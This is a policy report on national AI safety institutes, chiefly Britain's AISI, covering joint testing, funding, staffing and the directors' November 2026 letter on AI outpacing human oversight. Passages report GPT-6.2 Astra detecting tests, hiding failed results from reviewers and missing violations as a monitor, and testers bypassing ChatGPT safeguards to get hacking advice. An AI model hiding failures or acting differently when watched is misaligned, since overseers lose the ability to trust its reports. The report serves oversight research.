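France noticed that the judges had to work out whether each task was malicious even though the testers already knew. It wrote simpler instructions for the judges and tried them in a full run on a model it hosted itself. South Korea varied the temperature and size of the models.

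The July 2026 guidance tells evaluators to grade every model's answers the same way and to check automatic graders against people. It gives them more freedom over how they prompt a model. To find the most a model can do, they may have to adapt their prompts to it. Two governments could therefore reasonably use different prompts, but each would have to publish its choices. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department, also asks evaluators to state the exact version and settings they tested and how uncertain the result is.

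### What passes between partners

Two governments can agree to things that would be hard to arrange among ten. Canada and Britain agreed to lend each other staff and share computing power, according to ISED's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*. AISI also promised to share its priority access to British public computing facilities for joint research. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note* describes a C$1 million partnership with AISI, signed in July 2025, to fund research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend.

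Singapore and South Korea followed up the July 2025 exercise with a bilateral test. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* reports that the earlier exercise had shown agents mishandling sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them. The two institutes designed more realistic tasks to find out why. Two partners can run such a follow-up much faster than nine, who would first have to translate every task and tool.

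Countries outside the International Network can also sign bilateral agreements. Norway is not a member, but on 12 November 2026 it signed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), which covers computing power, defence, AI security and international governance.

The closest partnership has been between AISI and the US centre, which tested OpenAI's o1 together before its release. Even in this case, both governments got access to the model from OpenAI rather than from each other.

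A method is easy to share because its owner loses nothing by giving away a copy. Anyone can download Inspect without identifying themselves to AISI. But when a company gives AISI confidential access to an unreleased model, AISI cannot pass that access to Canada or Kenya without the company's permission. The company has reason to refuse, since each new group of testers could leak information about the product or its weaknesses.

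Testers also have secrets, above all their unpublished test questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that developers and testers both need protection, and that current arrangements do especially little to protect testers. Involving a second government makes this harder because it has its own secret questions, and everyone must also trust its staff and computers.

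The International Network has avoided much of this difficulty by using open-weight models, which anyone can download. Every model known to have been tested for its first two reports was open-weight.

Governments can share test results more easily than models. AISI can tell an ally that a model broke into a network during a test without giving the ally access to the model. The details may still be sensitive if they rely on what the company told AISI in confidence about its safeguards. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argued that the two institutes should share some kinds of information with the other members of the international network of AI safety institutes, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. The EU's AI Office, a regulator, is also a member, and a company that privately shows AISI a weakness may not want a regulator to hear about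 it.

### The proposals of autumn 2026

On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. It asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, help verify that developers follow them, and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. It also called for countries in every region to have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. At launch it had 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission.

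Five of the International Network's ten members were represented: Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore. Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and the United States were not, and neither was China. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, acknowledged American opposition to international regulation but promised to keep seeking an agreement, according to a Politico report summarised by Uuk.

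Without the United States and China, the proposed institution could still write standards and test open-weight models. It would need the company's consent to inspect an unreleased model from OpenAI or Anthropic, and the White House could intervene, as it did when it asked the companies to withhold models from AISI. The institution might look much like the existing network with more members, at least at first.

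On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed a more detailed text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The governments included Britain, France and Japan, but not the United States, and the companies included Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository, which could include testing tools and the results of stress tests. If they do, a country with three specialists could compare several institutes' results for the same model without negotiating with any of the institutes. The declaration sets no deadline and does not name anyone to run the repository.

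On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, made the most direct offer of help, saying that other countries would be able to draw on AISI's skills and knowledge to help make frontier models safe (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The offer was part of a push for a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

The announcement did not explain which countries could use AISI, who would pay, or whether those countries would see confidential results. AISI could train foreign officials and help them set up Inspect fairly cheaply. To run tests on request for 20 governments, it would have to hire many more people or take staff away from its own work.

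### Pooling and national institutes

CSIS argued that governments could save time, staff and money by dividing up research instead of repeating it. Zero Energy supports this, since it would be wasteful for ten countries each to build a similar network. But some repetition is useful. France improved on Singapore's scoring instructions because it was working on the same test, and under a strict division of labour the problem with those instructions might have gone unnoticed.

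Pooling also gives governments a reason to free-ride. If AISI will publish whether a new model can break into a company's network, a finance minister in Canada or Norway may see little reason to pay for a second test. Britain gains influence when others adopt its methods, but British taxpayers may not fund everyone's tests indefinitely. Free-riding governments also lose out because other countries have little reason to study their particular problems. The July 2025 exercise included ten tasks on phishing, impersonation and other fraud only because Kenya wrote them.

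Adan and colleagues are more worried about dependence. In all three exercises, the institutes that led the work also ran the models. Kenya and Canada have no recorded model runs in any exercise. Singapore ran Kenya's fraud tasks and scored them by its own method, and Kenya has no documented right to repeat the test. The researchers found a similar pattern in 12 African evaluation projects. Where Africans designed the work but did not control the computers, funding or model access, they had at most partial independence.

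Adan and colleagues admit that this finding follows partly from their definitions, because they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. It is also unclear from the reports whether Canada and Kenya wanted a larger role. Canada, a rich country with its own institute, could presumably have run some models if it had chosen to. The argument is still persuasive for a government trying to build capacity. Cohen and Levinthal's theory implies that Kenyan officials who only write tasks and label answers will learn less about testing than the Singaporeans who run the models.

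The events of 2026 show the danger of depending on one supplier. For most of September, AISI's riskiest hacking tests were on hold and it had no access to Mythos 5.1. Governments that relied on AISI for warnings about hacking would have lost those warnings at the same time. They would also have depended indirectly on the White House, and they have less influence over it than Britain does.

The case for governments pooling their work is strongest for building tests and checking open-weight models, because neither requires a company's permission. Each country still needs a few people who can run a borrowed test, adapt it to local languages and tell when a result looks wrong. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint exercise get direct access to the models and lead at least one part. This would slow the exercises down, but more governments would be able to work alone if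 a partner lost access.

A regional group could also become a second supplier of tests and expertise. Norway will make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). The region's ministers have also adopted a joint statement on digital sovereignty, which addresses overreliance on a few providers of critical infrastructure. A shared testing team could similarly reduce reliance on a few sources of expertise. It could start with Inspect and open-weight models, and check AISI's findings in languages that Britain has little reason to test.

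## How technical findings reach government decisions

After a government has run or borrowed a test, the result can have an effect through four main routes, each of which depends on different people.

| Route | Who has to act | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes | The developer | Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards after government testers got past them |
| Advice | Ministers and security agencies | AISI wrote to the prime minister in November 2026 about the pace of AI progress |
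| Technical standards | Standards bodies, and the companies that follow their standards | AISI published a paper on best practice in October 2026 |
| Enforcement | A regulator | The European Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents |

Without powers of enforcement, AISI has to persuade either the companies or the rest of the government.

### Fixes by developers

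The fastest result of a technical finding is usually a fix by the developer, who can change a model's safeguards without waiting for a minister. The British science department stated in its annual report for 2025–26 that AISI found dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, a claim that Cavanaugh and Camilleri repeat. There seems to be no public record of how many of these the developers fixed, how serious they were, or whether the developers would have found them anyway. Eastern Eye reported in August 2026 that AISI's findings were helping developers strengthen their safety measures, but such a general statement is weak evidence.

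Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts of their work with AISI are better evidence, because they are detailed enough to show that testing changed products. However, a company can often tighten its safeguards and still release a model on time. There is no known case of a developer delaying or cancelling a release because of AISI's results.

AISI could make its effect easier to judge by publishing, for each vulnerability, when it told the developer, when the developer fixed it and whether the fix worked when retested. It could leave out the technical details that would help an attacker.

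### The warning to businesses

AISI's findings on Anthropic's Mythos Preview reached ministers quickly. On 15 April 2026, two ministers, Kendall and Jarvis, told business leaders in *AI cyber threats* (2026) that the most serious cyberattacks had long depended on a small number of highly skilled criminals, and that new models were becoming able to do the same work. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) linked the warning to AISI's finding that Mythos was substantially better at attacking computer systems than any model the institute had tested before.

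Ministers might have sent a similar letter without AISI, because some of the new models' abilities were already public. But AISI's test meant they did not have to rely on a company's claims about those abilities.

The government was slower to prepare its own departments. In late November a cyberattack took services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the attack's speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI, although investigations were continuing. He then asked for a rapid review of every department's cyber defences, more than seven months after ministers had warned businesses about theirs.

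The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would toughen the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water. According to the Prime Minister's Office, ministers will add a commitment to review whether the rules should also cover government services.

### AISI's paper on best practice

On 22 September 2026 Burnham told the United Nations that Britain would work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely and with appropriate transparency. The AI Security Institute followed on 12 October with *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, a paper on what developers should do.

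The paper identifies two connected gaps. Models have improved faster than several of the practices companies use to oversee them and manage risk, and risks now appear earlier, while models are still in development. A test shortly before release cannot prevent harm that a model has already caused inside the company or during an earlier test, as in the summer's incidents.

AISI sets out the new practices and controls it considers most urgent, drawing on three years of testing models and on its work with companies and the US centre. It says it wants to contribute to an industry-wide effort and is "not seeking to mandate requirements". It adds that the resulting best practice could later inform formal technical standards.

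AISI has reasons for restraint besides its lack of legal powers. Developers know most about how they run agents internally, so AISI needs their help to find out which controls work. Detailed rules could also go out of date quickly, as the 2025 joint test's result on token limits did.

Companies can ignore voluntary practices, and a company racing a competitor has the most reason to. Once developers and testers have learned which practices work, legislators could refer to those practices in law. The EU has done something similar by linking a voluntary code of practice to legal duties.

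### The letter of 29 November

De Zoete and Burnikell, AISI's directors, wrote a four-page letter to Burnham on 29 November 2026, and his office published it the next day. They warned that AI companies increasingly use their models to develop the next ones. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* explains that if AI did all of this work without needing human intervention, the result would be "recursive self-improvement". The directors wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

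*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the letter at length, and the German blog post *#waskannschonpassieren* (ai-monitor, 2026) summarises many of its figures. Much of the evidence on the pace of progress comes from the companies, and most of that on the limits of oversight comes from AISI's tests.

| Finding in the letter | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Each OpenAI researcher directs nearly six eight-hour days of AI agents' work per working day, up from half a day at the start of 2026 | OpenAI |
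| OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of these research tasks, which take several hours, without human help | OpenAI |
| AI led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February | Anthropic |
| An automated monitor flagged about 100,000 records of agents' work at Anthropic, and people read about 50 of them | Apparently Anthropic |
| AI's help makes models improve about twice as fast as before | METR's estimate, from companies' internal data |
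| The length of hacking tasks that models can complete was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 in under five | AISI's tests |
| GPT-6.2 Astra suspected a test in 85% of runs, although the testers had tried to disguise the tests | AISI's tests |
| When GPT-6.2 Astra checked another model's behaviour, it missed 19% of known violations, and 51% when it could also read that model's reasoning | AISI's tests |

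Faisal notes that nobody has independently audited the headline figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. These figures also measure how much work AI does rather than how much progress it makes. Agents' work at OpenAI grew roughly twelvefold in 2026, but METR's estimate implies a far smaller effect on the speed of progress.

AISI can test a model but has no right to watch a company do research. Its advice to the prime minister on pace therefore relied partly on information the companies chose to share, the dependence von Knebel warns about. This could bias the figures in either direction, because a company might exaggerate automation to impress investors or play it down to avoid regulation.

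AISI's own results are more reliable but narrower. AISI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra hid failed results from reviewers. The 51% figure is surprising because a reviewer with more information should catch more violations. The other model's reasoning may have contained excuses that Astra accepted. This result is worrying because companies already use AI to check AI, since people cannot read everything that thousands of agents write. But it concerns one model, and another might be a better monitor.

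The directors also told Burnham that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend, and no reliable evidence that current techniques could make more capable systems safe. This judgement about the state of research does not show that the techniques will fail.

Their main forecast was more cautious than some of the coverage suggests. They wrote that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The forecast has no date or probability, so it will be hard to check. In the primer, published the same day as the letter, AISI points out that people still set research priorities and that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

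### What the government concluded

On 30 November Burnham read the forecast, including its caveat, to the House of Commons Liaison Committee, which questions prime ministers. He concluded that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point" and that humans must always keep control of AI systems. The first statement goes somewhat further than AISI's forecast, and the second is a political principle that no test could prove.

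Burnham also said there were more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, explains that this figure counts attacks reported to the NCSC. The rise suggests that attackers are using AI more, though victims may also be recognising or reporting more of these attacks. It provides little evidence about whether AI will soon improve itself without people.

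The government announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which Burnham will chair. It will also use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI, based on four proposed guardrails:

1. **Control.** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. **Transparency.** Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
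3. **Independent verification.** Outside experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. **AI for good.** AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

AISI must publish details of new international standards for discussion before a G20 meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

Better transparency and verification would reduce AISI's reliance on figures it cannot check. The guardrail on control is harder to meet, because AISI had just told Burnham that nobody knows how to guarantee control. Governments could ask developers to hold back a model until they can show people can control it, but Burnham did not propose this.

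AISI had probably helped to shape the policy in private before its directors' letter set out the reasons for it in public. The letter is unlikely to have changed the prime minister's mind overnight, because he had promised in September to work on standards and had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the directors wrote to him. The Budget had also already provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

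Publication was still useful, because members of Parliament could compare the prime minister's claims with his advisers' evidence. Members had found AISI hard to reach. In September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that its request for a meeting had not been confirmed after almost two months.

Within a week of the letter's publication, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory independent testing in Britain. This seems to conflict with the guardrail on verification. But Reynolds was worried about rules that Britain made alone, so the two positions are compatible if ministers want every major country to adopt the same rule. Britain would then have no compulsory testing until other countries agreed.

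### Advice without the power to delay a release

Critics of this system argue that a government that can only advise will change little when a company wants to launch a product. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's November list of gaps included the lack of a "power to stop", of mandatory incident reporting, and of controls on how companies use models internally. An earlier letter published by UK Parliament asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the attack on Hugging Face.

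The release of GPT-6.2 Astra supports the critics' view. The model went on sale about four days after AISI finished the Zero Energy test. AISI could not have stopped the release even if it had thought OpenAI's tightened safeguards were inadequate.

The main reply is that early warning helps a government prepare, whatever the company decides. This argument is most convincing for defence. The New York Times reported that AISI works with the national security agencies on emerging threats. The NCSC can advise hospitals and businesses without a developer's permission. Early warning has had less effect on law so far, because the cyber bill mainly regulates organisations that attackers might target, not the companies that build frontier models.

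The evidence from diplomacy is mixed. In May 2026 The New York Times reported that the Trump administration was considering rules for vetting models that resembled parts of the British approach. Four months later the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from AISI. The Manchester Compact is still only a plan, and G20 leaders do not meet under Britain's presidency until November 2027, which Burnham acknowledged was longer than the world could wait.

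The added value of a power to delay a release depends partly on the danger. Companies can repair their systems before hackers get a new model, so a few weeks' warning could prevent many attacks. There may be no comparable defence against a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, in which case advice is a poor substitute for stopping the release.

Even a power to stop releases would not cover companies' internal use of their models. According to ai-monitor, De Zoete and Burnikell's letter describes companies using their most capable models internally for months before release, and some models may never be released. To control internal use, Britain would need a law that covers development as well as sales, and AISI would need to know that the models exist.

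## Comparing capacity across countries

Burnham's advisers could show him their own test results because Britain employs more than 100 people with the technical skills to produce them. It is hard to tell which other governments could do the same. Some count all their staff while others count only specialists, and some announce several years of funding together. Even the size of the team is unknown for most of the ten governments below.

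### Ten governments side by side

Each known entry in the table is dated because these figures change quickly. "Unknown" does not mean zero, so France and India may have many good testers. The table includes the US centre, the American government's testing body, only for comparison.

| Government | Technical staff | Annual money | Access before release | Legal power over developers | Published evaluations |
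|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | More than 100 (June 2026) | £66m (June 2026) | Yes, voluntary; interrupted in September 2026 | None to compel access (December 2026) | Many, including GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2026) |
| EU | Most of the 36 to 40 people in the safety unit (2026) | Unknown; €46.5m at launch (2024) | No clear right; some access by agreement (2026) | Can demand documents and access, order recalls and impose fines (August 2026) | Joint tests (2025) |
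| Japan | Unknown; about 30 staff of all kinds (March 2026) | Unknown | No joint evaluations with companies by March 2026 | Can investigate and give guidance, without penalties (2025) | Yes, including GLM-5.3 (October 2026) |
| South Korea | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Ministry can inspect and impose small fines (January 2026) | Joint tests (2025) |
| Singapore | Unknown | Unknown; S$50m start-up grant (2022) | Unknown | Institute has none (2024) | Led joint tests (2025) |
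| Canada | Unknown | C$10m on average (2024–29) | Unknown | Unknown; an AI bill lapsed in January 2025 | No recorded model runs in the joint tests (2024–25) |
| Australia | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; memorandum with Anthropic (April 2026) | Institute has none; regulators keep theirs (November 2025) | Joint tests (2025) |
| France | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | EU law, through the Commission (August 2026) | Joint tests (2025) |
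| India | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| China | Unknown; spread across several laboratories | Unknown | Yes, for domestic public chatbots (2024) | Regulator can delay a launch (2024) | Yes, by state-backed laboratories (February 2026) |
| US centre (yardstick) | Unknown | About $10m (2026) | Yes, voluntary (2025) | None of its own (2024) | Yes, including OpenAI's o1 (2024) |

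Britain is the only one of the ten whose technical staff count and annual budget are both known, so the table cannot be used to rank them by staff or budget.

Budgets are a poor guide to influence. AISI's £66 million a year is about $88 million at the exchange rate The New York Times used in May 2026, nearly nine times the US centre's budget. Yet in September 2026 the White House put AISI behind American agencies in the queue for new models. AISI's budget lets it test a model well once it has access, but the companies that make the models are American.

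The New York Times reported that AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos Preview for safety testing in April 2026. In June, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was among the few organisations to receive Mythos and Fable before their launch, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

A "yes" in the access column can also cover different kinds of access. The AI Security Institute says it has privileged access to companies' "development approaches", but The New York Times reported that its researchers are not told how the top models are trained. Both could be true if companies explain their safety methods but not their training methods. In China, officials can question a chatbot before its launch, but they seem to look mainly for forbidden content.

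The last column needs the same caution because it counts both AISI's test of an unreleased OpenAI model and France's part in a joint exercise as published evaluations, although AISI's test took far more work and access. The EU's AI Office is still gathering advice on how to do some of this testing. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of the most capable models, which presumably means tests that outsiders carry out from inside a company.

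### Totals, annual budgets and grants

The most common mistake is to compare one government's total over several years with another's annual budget. Britain spends about nine times as much per year on AISI as the US spends on its centre. A reader of the New York Times might conclude that it spends 48 times as much, because the paper described AISI as backed by £360 million (about $480 million), which is a total over several years, and the US centre as receiving about $10 million "this year".

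According to the Centre for Future Generations, Canada's C$50 million covers five years, so it averages C$10 million a year, although actual annual spending may vary. Singapore's S$50 million (about US$37 million) is harder to compare. The government granted it in 2022 to set up the Digital Trust Centre, two years before the centre became a safety institute, and the Centre for Future Generations could not establish how much was left by 2024.

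The EU's €46.5 million was also start-up funding, which the Commission moved from existing budgets. It is less comparable to AISI's initial £100 million than it looks, because it had to support an office that also promotes European AI, while almost all of AISI's money was for studying advanced models and making them safer.

Research grants complicate the comparison in a different way because they pay for work outside government. AISI lists more than £15 million in grants without stating whether they come out of its £66 million. In March 2026 a British minister gave a larger figure, up to £27 million, for the Alignment Project, which funds outside research on AI alignment (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The project is a consortium, so some of that money may come from partners. If the £27 million includes Canada's C$1 million contribution to joint alignment research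 with AISI, adding the two countries' spending together would count that contribution twice.

A government that spends mostly on grants can have a sizeable budget but few people able to test a new model at short notice. Canada's institute fits this description better than AISI does. Grants still build expertise that the government might later hire or consult, but comparisons should count them separately from the salaries of in-house testers.

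A budget can understate an institute's capacity if the institute also has access to public computing facilities. AISI has priority access to facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, over 20 times its annual budget, though it doesn't own them and shares them with other researchers. A government without such facilities would need a larger budget to do the same work.

### Britain's funding since 2023

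AISI's funding shows how several correct figures can give a confusing picture.

| When reported | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | £100 million | Initial investment |
| September 2024 | No amount given | A commitment to keep annual funding at its 2024–25 level until 2030 |
| May 2026 | £360 million | Total government backing, over an unstated period |
| June 2026 | £66 million | One financial year |
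| October 2026 | £120 million | Additional investment, over an unstated period |

The Centre for Future Generations summarised the first two entries as "£100 million secured until 2030", but according to the full text, the annual funding came on top of the initial sum. Read alone, the summary could suggest that AISI had only £100 million for six years, or less than £17 million a year.

The New York Times's total of £360 million is close to the sum of the initial £100 million and four years at £66 million a year (£364 million). This may be a coincidence, since the newspaper did not explain its figure.

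HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced the extra £120 million on 24 October. The money is for testing new AI systems, doing research and developing technical standards. Its effect depends heavily on how many years it has to cover. If AISI spent it all in one year, its budget would nearly triple, from £66 million to £186 million. Spread over four years, it would add £30 million a year, a rise of about 45%. Spending it over several years seems more likely, because AISI could hardly hire enough good people to triple its work in one.

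The £120 million is only part of a wider security package, which the government has put at £500 million. The Treasury's announcement listed four security items:

- £165 million for biosecurity, including £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats;
- £120 million for AISI;
- £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy;
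- £60 million for AI-based cyber defences.

These add up to £415 million, so the other £85 million must come from elsewhere. Black Country Radio's *UK pledges to spend £600m to defend against AI health and security* (2026) gave a third total, £600 million. That figure may include the credits, worth up to £200 million, that OpenAI and Anthropic are giving the new laboratory to use their models, which would bring the four items to £615 million. But the companies set the value of the credits themselves, and the laboratory cannot use them to pay staff such as biologists.

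AISI's share is therefore about a quarter of the £500 million. The rest may make Britain safer, but most of it will not help the government test a frontier model. A separate £500 million, which the minister mentioned in the Lords in June, is for investment in British AI companies and is not part of AISI's budget.

### One European office, several headcounts

The EU publishes more staff figures than most governments, and they range from 36 to more than 140 within a few months of 2026.

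| Date | Number | Who it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | The whole AI Office |
| Spring 2026 | More than 140 | The whole AI Office |
| Spring 2026 | More than 40 | The safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds |
| July 2026 | 36 | The unit that evaluates frontier models |
| Late July 2026 | 71 | The safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit together |
| During 2027 | About 40 more | Posts expected across those two units |
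| By 2030 | At least 160 | Staff that outside experts want for supervising general-purpose models |

Pisonero Hernández reported the two spring figures from Virkkunen's answer to a member of the European Parliament. They fit the July figure of 71 fairly well, because only two of the office's six units enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists the other four, which deal with robotics research, innovation policy, health, and AI for the good of society.

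It is less clear why the count for the safety unit fell from more than 40 people in spring to 36 in July, the figure in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Some people may have left, or the Commission may have counted colleagues who work with the unit but do not belong to it. The New York Times put the unit at about 40 in late September, according to Uuk. The evidence supports an estimate of roughly 40 people, with little growth during 2026.

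Even official figures can be out of date. The Commission's page on the AI Office mentions a political agreement of May 2026 but still gives the staff total as more than 125, the figure Transformer reported the previous autumn.

Britain's AISI is larger than the EU's AI Office, both in total staff and in the number of people who can test frontier models. AISI employed about 250 people in August 2025, of whom about 90 were technical, according to Transformer. The AI Office has 140 people in total. The EU can look stronger than Britain when that total is compared with AISI's technical staff alone. The New York Times described AISI as having "roughly 100 employees", but it was presumably counting only technical staff.

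Hiring plans are also easy to count twice. In November 2025 MLex reported that the AI Office planned to hire 53 people, in July 2026 McNeil reported an expansion of 38, and Politis reported about 40 posts for 2027. Adding these would give about 131 new people, but the plans probably overlap. Some posts will stay empty for a while, since the pay, contracts and nationality rules limit who applies.

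### The call for 160 supervisors

Lawfare reported in May 2026 that the think tank Pour Demain had recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. A Czech technology site reported that eight think tanks and dozens of experts had asked the Commission for 160 staff in an open letter (AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026)). The site compared this number with the 36 people in the safety unit, which makes the gap look more than fourfold.

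That comparison is probably too harsh, because supervision also includes checking documents and copyright policies, which is partly the compliance unit's work. If the 71 people in both units count towards the target, the office needs to grow to about 2.25 times its present size. The posts planned for 2027 would bring it to about 111 people, leaving 49 posts to fill by 2030.

This target is also easily confused with an older plan for the AI Office's total staff. In autumn 2025 the office had more than 125 people and wanted 35 more by the end of the year, which would have made about 160. Pour Demain's recommendation concerns supervisors alone, so reaching that total would not meet it.

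Lawfare does not explain how the think tank arrived at 160, so the number is best treated as expert opinion. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the safety and compliance units needed at least 200 people. Both figures support the view that the current units are too small, but neither shows how many people would be enough.

### Staff-days per provider

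A simple calculation shows what these headcounts could mean for each company that the AI Office supervises:

staff-days per provider = staff × working days ÷ providers

The illustration below assumes that everyone works 220 days a year and divides their time equally among 30 providers. Thirty is a round number based on the AI Office's first requests for information, which went to more than 30 companies.

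| Staff | Calculation | Staff-days per provider per year |
|---|---|---|
| 36, the safety unit in July 2026 | 36 × 220 ÷ 30 | 264 |
| 71, both enforcement units | 71 × 220 ÷ 30 | About 521 |
| 111, both units with 40 more people | 111 × 220 ÷ 30 | 814 |
| 160, the recommended number | 160 × 220 ÷ 30 | About 1,173 |

A staff of 36 amounts to 1.2 full-time officials per provider, who have to read its documents, follow its new models, investigate incidents and prepare any legal case. Building one good test could take up all their time for a year. AISI took five months to build Zero Energy, which would be about 275 staff-days if three people had worked on it full-time.

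Assuming equal time for each of the 30 companies understates how closely the safety unit could oversee the most advanced models, because most of the companies do not make them. If the unit concentrated on ten companies, each would get 792 staff-days. A sensible regulator would give even more time to OpenAI or Anthropic after the summer's incidents, and very little to a small company with a less advanced model.

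By the same calculation, AISI's 100 technical staff could spend more than 7,300 days a year on each of the three companies with which it has public memoranda. This greatly overstates the time they spend testing those companies' models, since many of the staff do general research and AISI also studies open-weight models. But even a tenth of the staff could spend about 733 days on each company, nearly three times what the EU's safety unit could spend on each of 30 providers.

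Staff-days also don't measure skill. An experienced hacker may find problems in an afternoon that a newly hired lawyer would never find, and the EU's enforcement units employ both lawyers and engineers. Staff-days don't measure computing power either, and a team may have enough people to design a test but too few machines to run it many times. The AI Office's headcount also excludes the contractors and scientific panel members it can bring in.

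Automation may soon matter more than any of these. AI agents can run tests, sort through records and look for mistakes, so one official could do the work of several. A testing team that used agents as heavily as OpenAI's researchers do could try far more attacks on each model.

But the team would still have to check the results, because AI reviewers such as GPT-6.2 Astra miss some violations. Automation therefore increases the number of tests a team can run more than it improves the team's ability to judge the results. Developers are also using agents to work faster, which gives regulators more to examine. It is hard to say whether 264 staff-days in 2027 will achieve more or less than they would have in 2025.

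### Published comparisons

The broadest recent assessment, by Qiao and colleagues, covers 24 countries' readiness for frontier AI. It is useful for finding general weaknesses but less useful for ranking countries' testing teams, because readiness includes institutions and organisation as well as technical skill. It also relies on public information, which favours governments that publish a lot, such as Britain's.

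In 2024, the Centre for Future Generations compared six bodies from Britain, the EU, France, Japan, Singapore and the United States. It relied mostly on desk research, but also interviewed institute staff and researchers who study the institutes. It did not score the bodies, but said AISI would probably remain the leader because of its early start, funding and freedom to move quickly.

One of its measures was how soon each body hired senior technical staff after announcing its leaders. The American institute named a head of AI safety within 74 days, while the AI Office had appointed neither a head of its safety unit nor a chief scientist after 104 days. This measure was reasonable for new organisations and identified a real problem in Brussels, but it is a poor guide to their capacity two years later, when the important differences are in who has stayed and what they can test.

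The survey's prediction about AISI has held up well, but it was less accurate about the United States. It suggested that the country might play a smaller international role if its institute remained short of money. The institute's budget is still about $10 million, but the US government gained great influence over other countries' testing through its power over American companies, which a comparison of institutes alone will not show.

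Adan and colleagues used a narrower method, recording which governments ran the models in the International Network's joint tests. This is a better indicator of technical capacity than a budget, because a government that runs a test has to set up the software and deal with the results. But the method covers only three exercises, and a government that played a small role in them doesn't necessarily lack skill.

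Measures of results could be even more informative. AISI published its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that, in another test, AISI staff took about six hours to get past the safeguards of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model and obtain hacking advice. If several institutes attacked the same version of a model under the same conditions, their times would give a fairly direct comparison of skill. For now, this comparison would have to use open-weight models, since few governments can get the same access to closed ones.

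## Legal basis, independence and changes of mandate

AISI has the largest known budget of any government testing body, yet a prime minister could move, split or close it without asking Parliament. Ministers have already changed its focus once. It also depends on help from the companies whose models it tests, and the government keeps giving it new work. Any of these could cause Britain to lose the expertise it has built since 2023.

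### A body that ministers can move

In July 2026, in his first week as prime minister, Andy Burnham abolished the science department that housed AISI. Rishi Sunak had created the department less than three and a half years earlier. The Cabinet Office took over AISI, AI strategy and the job of getting the civil service to use AI.

The move brought AISI closer to the prime minister but split the officials it works with between departments. The business department now handles AI investment, and the culture department handles cyber security. *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reported on 11 September that a few policy areas had still not been assigned to a department and some staff did not know where they would work. A consultant quoted in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) had given up on getting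 anything done before September or October.

The incident in AISI's hacking tests began on 25 July, so its managers had to deal with it while ministers were dismantling the institute's parent department. There is no evidence that the reorganisation contributed to the incident. When AISI published de Zoete and Burnikell's letter on 30 November, its website still placed the institute in the abolished department.

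The Government Digital Service, which puts public services online, began in 2011. It had considerable early success, but Ball writes that it relied on the Cabinet Office's authority to overrule reluctant departments. In July it moved to the culture department, which has traditionally had little political influence. The same reorganisation therefore strengthened one expert unit's position and weakened another's, and a later prime minister could reverse either decision.

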